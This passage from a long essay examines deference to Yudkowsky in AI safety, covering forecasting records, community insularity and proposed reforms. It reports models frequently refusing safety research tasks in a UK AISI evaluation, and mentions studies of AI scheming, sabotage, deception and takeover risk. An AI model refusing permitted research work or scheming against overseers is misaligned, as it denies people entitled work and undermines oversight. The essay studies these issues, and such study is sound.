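Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't follow. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that scores 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for everything else, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a harmless machine. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Shah added that the talk could also be read as making a better argument, that people will build AIs to get things done, that such systems will probably keep their goals separate from their beliefs about the world, and that some of those goals may be bad. He had more sympathy for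 this argument, though less than Yudkowsky seemed to have. He also said that similar rhetoric had led him to believe the flawed version for a while. He could have made that mistake without deferring to anyone, because a founder's compressed argument can mislead a careful reader who is trying to follow it.

### What Garfinkel took back

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a long list of second thoughts. He said his central claim, that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers, was "importantly under-supported". He had set Yudkowsky's mistakes against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights without explaining how to weigh them. He would now either defend the claim properly or present the examples only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

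He also said he had picked the examples that immediately came to mind, to show the main belief behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He then realised that he couldn't prove these were the main beliefs, and that a longer search would probably turn up successes. He didn't want to spend time on a full review, so he called the examples "cherry-picked" and added warnings.

He now wanted to claim only that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough reasons to be very confident of a sudden takeoff. He thought he might drop the coherence example altogether. But he still believed the record suggested a strong bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

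Habryka noticed that the two clearest failures, on nanotechnology and the early date for AI, both came from very early in Yudkowsky's career. The later examples count as failures only for readers who already share Garfinkel's opinion of the arguments. Garfinkel's list is therefore good evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement at twenty, but much weaker evidence about his judgement at forty.

Garfinkel's remaining complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with this record. Bensinger pointed to a 20,000-word series of essays in which Yudkowsky described his youthful errors, including "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". Garfinkel remembered the essays as explaining why Yudkowsky was slow to see that AI was dangerous, but had found nothing about what someone now predicting a different catastrophe should learn from the failed nanotechnology forecast.

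### "Death with Dignity" as evidence of deference

Garfinkel decided to publish after Yudkowsky's "die with dignity" post, which appeared on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky was serious, though some readers took the post for a joke because of its date. He wanted people to keep improving the odds of survival while accepting that they would almost certainly fail.

The post had few new arguments, so Garfinkel took the strong reaction to it as a sign of deference. But Yudkowsky's case had been public for months. He had given similar odds in September 2021, and late that year MIRI released conversations in which he explained, over hundreds of thousands of words, why he thought AI would be so hard to make safe. Then in June 2022, shortly before Garfinkel's post, he published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Any of these could have frightened the people Garfinkel was worried about.

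One commenter doubted that many readers had finished the conversations, which were very long and had no summaries, and thought people might read some of the arguments and then adopt Yudkowsky's judgement of how strong they were. Another said they would probably have ignored "AGI Ruin" if a stranger had posted it, but read it carefully because of Yudkowsky's record and writing skill. A newcomer had assumed that nobody challenged the confident predictions of doom because people revered him.

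These comments are decent evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas carried authority, but weaker evidence on whether his name changed anyone's estimate. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the same text to two similar groups of readers, with his name shown to only one group, and comparing how far their estimates move.

### The successes his defenders named

Garfinkel's critics mostly agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but they complained that the list left out his greatest success, taking the danger of AI seriously when hardly anyone else did. One called him the best person in the world to listen to on the subject between about 2004 and 2014, but on reflection thought Bostrom had been slightly better over twenty years. The same commenter compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years before his colleagues but also predicted that the Nazis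 would win the war.

Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky had probably done a great deal of good, but distinguished his influence from his accuracy. He imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no effect on the world, but his judgement would have been just as good or bad.

Branwen credited Yudkowsky with insisting that a sufficiently intelligent AI wouldn't automatically be moral, when many people on SL4 had assumed it would. But another commenter found a December 1998 exchange on the Extropians list in which Yudkowsky wanted to let a superintelligence choose its own morality, and Bostrom told him that a mind could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. People who later took this view from Yudkowsky were getting an idea that Bostrom had once tried to explain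 to him.

In 1999 Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. A defender of his forecast, writing in about 2023, guessed that it implied a probability of about 15% for the years 2025 to 2030, whereas even the more thoughtful people in 1999 would have said 1%. If such an AI does arrive in those years, Yudkowsky will have given the correct outcome fifteen times the probability they did. Both percentages are the defender's reconstruction, but the general point is fair, since most people then didn't think the question was worth asking.

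Several commenters preferred Christiano's list, "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer", which appeared the same month. Christiano agreed that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, that dangerous systems might come soon, and that experts may not agree about the danger in time. He also thought that once AI had a large impact, the world would more likely take years than decades to become unrecognisable. But he expected AI to improve AI much as human researchers do, with no sudden threshold, and to become useful for safety research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought people could learn a lot from earlier failures, and that Yudkowsky was far too confident that they couldn't.

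Ngo was right to count these agreements in Yudkowsky's favour, but few of them were forecasts that anyone could score in 2022.

### The verdicts in late 2026

Four more years of progress have changed some of the scores.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Verdict in 2022 | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010 | Wrong | Wrong |
| AI beyond human level around 2020 | Wrong | Too early, but much closer than it looked |
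| A small team with modest computers builds the decisive AI | Probably wrong | Wrong about every leading system so far |
| One AI suddenly leaves the world behind | Disputed | Progress has sped up, but rivals keep pace |
| Coherence arguments show that AI will be dangerous | Disputed | Disputed |

Of the founder's judgements, the 2020 date has gained the most credibility. An OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and the leading companies are discussing how to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight. His 1999 forecast was a good one even though it missed this by several years, but his forecast that his own institute would get there first was not.

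Recent evidence has strengthened Hanson's case that accumulated content matters more than clever design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on different combinations of the public data and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, or about 51% a year, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 24% a year. But the experiment used little computing power and mostly easy tests, and finding better ways to filter data also takes insight.

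Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. The many skills this process can teach a machine give some support to Yudkowsky's side of the debate, while the amount of text it needs gives some support to Hanson's.

Pachocki also released figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text before any further training. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss. For a text of *N* pieces, it is:

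loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability the model gave to each piece)

Better predictions give a lower loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written with Tom Cunningham for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, as in the formula, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

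Garfinkel had argued in 2022 that the previous decade of progress made Yudkowsky's forecast very likely to fail. A break this sharp makes the past a less reliable guide to the speed of AI progress. But it isn't a hard takeoff, and it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once.

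Other measures show earlier breaks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and attributed the speedup to models trained to reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps by adopting the same kind of training. Much of this wouldn't show up in loss because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. A company catching up a year later fits Hanson's expectation that competitors would copy what works.

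Yudkowsky may still turn out to be right that AI will accelerate its own development. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 item on METR's *Notes* page, Thomas Kwa argued that this plausibly means coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers there get done. So far this looks more like what Christiano described, with AI speeding up research gradually and people still involved. Nobody has shown that the feedback is strong enough to cause runaway progress.

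Someone who deferred to Yudkowsky in 2001 would have been right that advanced AI deserved attention but wrong about whether his institute could build it. His judgement was least reliable about his own team's prospects, which donors and recruits most needed to know about and were least able to check.

### What a list of mistakes can't measure

A hit rate is the share of predictions that were correct, and it can't be calculated from Garfinkel's list because the list doesn't include the total number of predictions. Suppose a critic looks for mistakes among a forecaster's 1,000 predictions and publishes five. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time has made 100 mistakes, and one who is right half the time has made 500. The critic could easily find five in either case, so the list doesn't help tell the two forecasters apart.

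Five predictions drawn at random would help a great deal. The chance that all five are wrong is about:

- 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, for the forecaster who is right 90% of the time
- 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, for the one who is right half the time

If five predictions picked at random all proved wrong, they would therefore favour the worse record by more than 3,000 to 1. A list of successes chosen by Yudkowsky's admirers has the same defect as Garfinkel's list.

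A hand-picked list can still refute a sweeping claim. The nanotechnology example is enough to refute the claim that Yudkowsky had never been badly wrong about the end of the world. Garfinkel's original idea could also have worked without a random sample, because a person has only a few beliefs important enough to organise a career around, and a reviewer could list them all. But the reviewer would have to identify those beliefs before checking how they turned out.

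To sample Yudkowsky's predictions fairly, researchers would first choose the sources, such as his messages to the Extropians list and SL4, his essays and his papers. They would then decide what counts as a prediction and draw some at random. One group, without knowing the outcomes, would write down what each prediction meant and how confident it sounded, and another group would score it. Repeated statements of the same belief would count once, so ten messages predicting nanotechnology by 2010 would count as one prediction.

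They would also need to do the same for Hanson, Bostrom and others who wrote about the same questions. A raw hit rate makes cautious forecasters look better than they are, so the best comparison is between the probabilities that different people gave to the same event.

Even a count of Yudkowsky's correct predictions might not show how reliable his judgement was. If he got 15 of 25 independent predictions right, his hit rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. That range includes both a mediocre forecaster and a very good one, and there may not be 25 independent predictions about the future of AI to find. Yudkowsky has also grown reluctant to give dates, and has called "naming particular years" a "cognitively harmful sort of activity". A sample limited to forecasts with deadlines would therefore probably over-represent the guesses he made in his youth.

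## Does the pattern persist in alignment research today?

In 2004 all of the Singularity Institute's donations went towards one man's subsistence salary. By late 2025, one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had spent more than $205 million in about two years on groups preparing for powerful AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had grown about twentyfold in three years.

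Newcomers also have more authorities to choose from. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of who works on what, lists several safety teams at Google DeepMind alone. *AI discourse analyzed* ranked AI accounts on Twitter by an authority score and sorted the top 740 or so into five camps, including a "pragmatic safety establishment" and a group who think doom is likely. With several leaders to follow, people are less likely to share one person's mistakes, provided the leaders reached their views separately.

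### A study of the community from outside

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues began studying how people in AI safety produce and spread knowledge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) covers four activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other and hold together a single community with shared values and methods. In the introduction, they describe a hypothetical student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, moves on to the forums, chooses a career to reduce the risks of AI, joins a technology company, and spends evenings reading research on the same forums.

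In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the team started from the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity. This was a practical way to find people, but it also made the team likely to find a close-knit network, because people with the same funder often know each other.

She said that members came mostly from a few subjects, including computer science, mathematics, philosophy and physics, and had read the same few books. She named the authors Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord but not Yudkowsky, though she also mentioned blogs. The study didn't separate the effects of shared reading from those of deference.

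Ahmed is openly critical of the AI safety community and thinks universities and governments fell for hype. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimated that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety. She complains that non-expert readers may mistake their views for the consensus among AI researchers.

### Publishing among friends

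Transformer found that safety researchers often avoid academic journals and conferences because they are in a hurry. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

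The field does produce many conference papers, though. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an analysis of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, found that 97.1% appeared at machine-learning and language-processing venues. The sample can't show how much other work went straight to forums. The analysis also found that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field are almost absent from these papers. Reviewers are therefore checking experiments on existing models, while the larger claims about where AI is heading mostly appear in books, reports and forum posts.

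One team of researchers quoted by Transformer worried that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, resembled experiments fifty years ago in which researchers convinced themselves that apes were learning language. They noted that a small, overlapping group of authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, had written most of the scheming papers. They wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously.

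### Is Yudkowsky still the central figure?

Some critics still treat the field as Yudkowsky's. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) to answer people who say that the company's work will destroy the world. They admitted that AI safety has no standard argument or unifying text, but they considered Yudkowsky its "central figure", so they replied to the book he had just published with Nate Soares.

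They complained that the book gives almost no evidence that current training methods produce AIs with alien motives. It lists misbehaviour such as a chatbot praising Hitler, but they pointed out that Hitler was human, so this looks like a human fault. The book also compares training to evolution, but they objected that evolution can only change an animal's genes, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network and so controls the result much more closely. They concluded that the theory is closer to theology than to science because it fits any behaviour an AI might show.

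One reader replied that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence today proves little. Another thought it didn't matter whether an AI's motives were alien, because a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish desires could also be a disaster. The second reply shows why refuting Yudkowsky's arguments doesn't refute the field's. Christiano, for example, rejects Yudkowsky's idea of a sudden threshold and still thinks AI may well take power from humanity.

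A defender of the essay said it was needed because so many effective altruists believe Yudkowsky and Soares, then added that this impression might be wrong. Nobody in the exchange offered figures.

Researchers' choice of work is some evidence against the picture of them as Yudkowsky's followers. He wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In the sample, 72% of papers were about studying the insides of existing models, attacking them to find faults, or training them to behave better. The researchers may privately agree with him, but they haven't adopted his strategy.

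### Leaders, funders and forums

About 35% of those papers were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent surge of interest in one branch of this work "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. If he is right, authority over ideas has moved from people on a mailing list to the leaders of a company.

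But students may also choose research because it is funded, without holding any particular belief about it. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." In that case, a funder's power is closer to the owner power of a forum's founder, because the funder decides which lines of work can continue. Neither kind of power is complete. Google DeepMind, for example, has since pulled back from some of its own interpretability research.

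Companies can also keep criticism from being published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous recollections from one company. If they are accurate, its published research understates internal doubts, much as the SL4 archive leaves out objections that members kept to themselves.

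The forums still have gatekeepers too. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a person must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. LessWrong's moderators can ban a persistent critic, as they did in 2025. These controls may keep the discussion good, but they let people who hold the prevailing views decide who can challenge those views on the forums. It isn't clear how much forum votes change anyone's opinions.

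Distrust of ordinary experts may make some people more deferential. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Asterisk that rationalists do outsource their thinking, "but not to the typical authorities". Someone who decides that society is wrong but doubts they can do better themselves may look for a person who seems to have the answers.

No published survey seems to measure how much alignment researchers defer, or to whom. The closest is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024 about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. The interviewer asked participants to use their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others. This is a sensible way to collect independent opinions, but it means the answers can't show how much participants normally defer. Some participants did list insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes.

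### When a test can settle the question

Authority should matter less where anyone can try an idea and see the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten faults that public tests can already detect, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). They had AI agents propose training methods, try each one on a small model for about half an hour, and learn from the scores. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

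share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third gets:

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

An agent therefore couldn't win by doing well on one test and ignoring another.

For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150, and if 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the top score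 about 2.6 standard errors too high. But for all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues then tested something close to deference. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well.

Earlier work influenced where the agents started, but they did not always stick with it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which built on a well-known paper. On two other faults, they changed approach when a different one scored better.

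People still had to choose the tests, and they chose tests for faults that researchers already studied widely. A danger that nobody has thought to measure is not scored. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research is hard to check, so people and AI agents may miss the same systematic errors and become confident that a dangerous system is safe. Dai had a similar fear about Yudkowsky's philosophy in 2013.

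### When experts have to judge in advance

Funders and research leaders usually have to choose between projects before there are results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well safety researchers agree on such choices. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

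Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Afterwards, they agreed on 49% of all comparisons. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

A simple model shows what these figures could mean for deference. Suppose one proposal really is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

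agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If researchers agree 53% of the time, a funder who follows one of them will choose the better proposal about 62% of the time. If they agree 68% of the time, that rises to 80%. A majority of eleven researchers who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 80% of the time if they judged separately, but only 62% if ten of them copied the first. These figures may be too high, because researchers who share a mistaken taste will also agree with each other.

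The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience, and had about six minutes to judge each proposal alone. Nothing in the study suggests that leading researchers with more time would do much better, though they might. Anyone who wants others to trust their research taste should be able to show a record of good choices.

Baig and colleagues also examined why researchers disagreed. In 37% of cases, the cause was a misreading, a confusing or ambiguous text, or ignorance of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, the researchers weighed a proposal's importance, practicality or originality differently.

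Using AI judges didn't solve this problem. The study selected 92 pairs of proposals in which researchers clearly preferred one. The best model in the study matched their choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

### Independent replication

Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, wants alignment researchers to follow a code of eight principles, including independent checks on important claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found none that cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. When a sample of *n* papers contains no examples, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Navaie used is:

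1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 13.84 = 27.8%

More than a quarter of all alignment papers could therefore contain such a check. The method also misses later replications, since a paper can't cite work done after it.

Under the code, anyone claiming that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need another team to repeat the work or try to break it. A lottery would also select some claims for checking, so that companies couldn't avoid checks by downplaying their strongest claims. If the lottery picked one claim in ten, a company that published ten worthless results would have a 65% chance that at least one would be checked (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

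The code's demands include extra documentation, staff time and access to models. Navaie recognises that the first company to accept them would fall behind rivals that didn't, and suggests that conferences, funders or regulators impose the code on everyone. The code's benefits are unproven, since trials so far have tested only whether people can score papers consistently.

Replication would have done little to correct the plan to build Friendly AI, because the plan had no experimental results to repeat. Replication works best on claims that people can already test, and a founder's opinion should matter least for those claims.

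### Forecasts and adversarial collaboration

Recording a forecast before seeing the result stops people from deciding afterwards that they had expected it. Chen and colleagues used a version of this practice, requiring each AI agent to write a short paper about its method, without results, that it couldn't change after seeing the score. Human researchers could do the same with a few hours' work.

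Recorded forecasts would also create the complete record that nobody has for Yudkowsky. They could address the 23% of disagreements in the study of research proposals that were about facts. Two researchers who disagree about whether a technique will work in new situations can each write down a probability and wait for the experiment. Forecasts won't help people who want different things from research, and a forecast about the end of the world can't be checked in time to be useful.

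Forecasts can also create new authorities. Ahmed and colleagues count forecasting among the activities that hold the community together, and a published average may influence the next person's estimate. People would reduce this influence by reporting their original probabilities, as Benson-Tilsen advises.

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on a test before either knows the outcome. Hertwig and Kahneman did this with the Linda problem but still disagreed about what the results meant. The paired discussions of research proposals suggest a similar limit. They took about an hour for fifteen proposals and uncovered misreadings and missing knowledge, but they didn't raise agreement overall.

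Yudkowsky and the founders of Mechanize would have trouble starting such a project. They would need a result on existing systems that his theory predicts and theirs doesn't, and Barnett and colleagues complain that he offers none. Looking for one together would still be useful, because failing to find one would show how much of the dispute can't be settled with current evidence.

### Paying for criticism

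Critics on the early lists were unpaid. Hibbard drafted his system of chip controls in three days, and Dai spent years writing comments. Funders could pay people to find faults in the most influential claims. Navaie suggests that they spend 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets on this, with grants for teams that have a credible plan to refute something important.

Researchers might find it easier to challenge a prominent colleague if doing so were their job. But a funder would choose the critics, who would soon learn which criticisms lead to another grant. *Transformer*, a magazine funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, is a mildly encouraging example. It published a long article about how closely Coefficient Giving's grantees are tied to each other and to the AI companies. One article doesn't show what would happen to a critic who said the funder's whole strategy was wrong.

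A funder could reduce its own influence by having people outside the field choose some of the critics, or by choosing at random among competent applicants. It would have to accept paying for some bad criticism. Replies would also take a long time, as Muehlhauser once complained, so the grants would need to cover the time of the people answering.

### Review from outside

In a survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), 98% of 51 experts agreed that AI companies should have third parties audit their models. Only 0.4% of the papers in *Whose Safety?* audit a system, although auditors may publish their findings elsewhere.

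Governments can do some of this work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested for Britain's AI Security Institute whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused some of the research tasks. But the institute has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. It described its tests of three Anthropic models as part of an "ongoing collaboration" with the company.

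Rival companies can also examine each other. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a pilot exercise from August 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. A competitor has a good reason to look for faults and the skill to find them. But researchers at both companies may have read the same books and trained in the same programmes, so they could easily overlook the same problems.

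Academic reviewers are more likely to have different assumptions, but they are slow and often overworked, and Transformer reports that some now hand their reviews to ChatGPT. They also mostly see finished papers, after researchers have chosen the question. To test idea authority, outsiders would have to review research agendas before the money is spent. A panel of economists, political scientists and security specialists could have examined MIRI's plan in 2011 without understanding the mathematics of Friendly AI, since several of Dai's objections were about rivals, secrecy and public consent.
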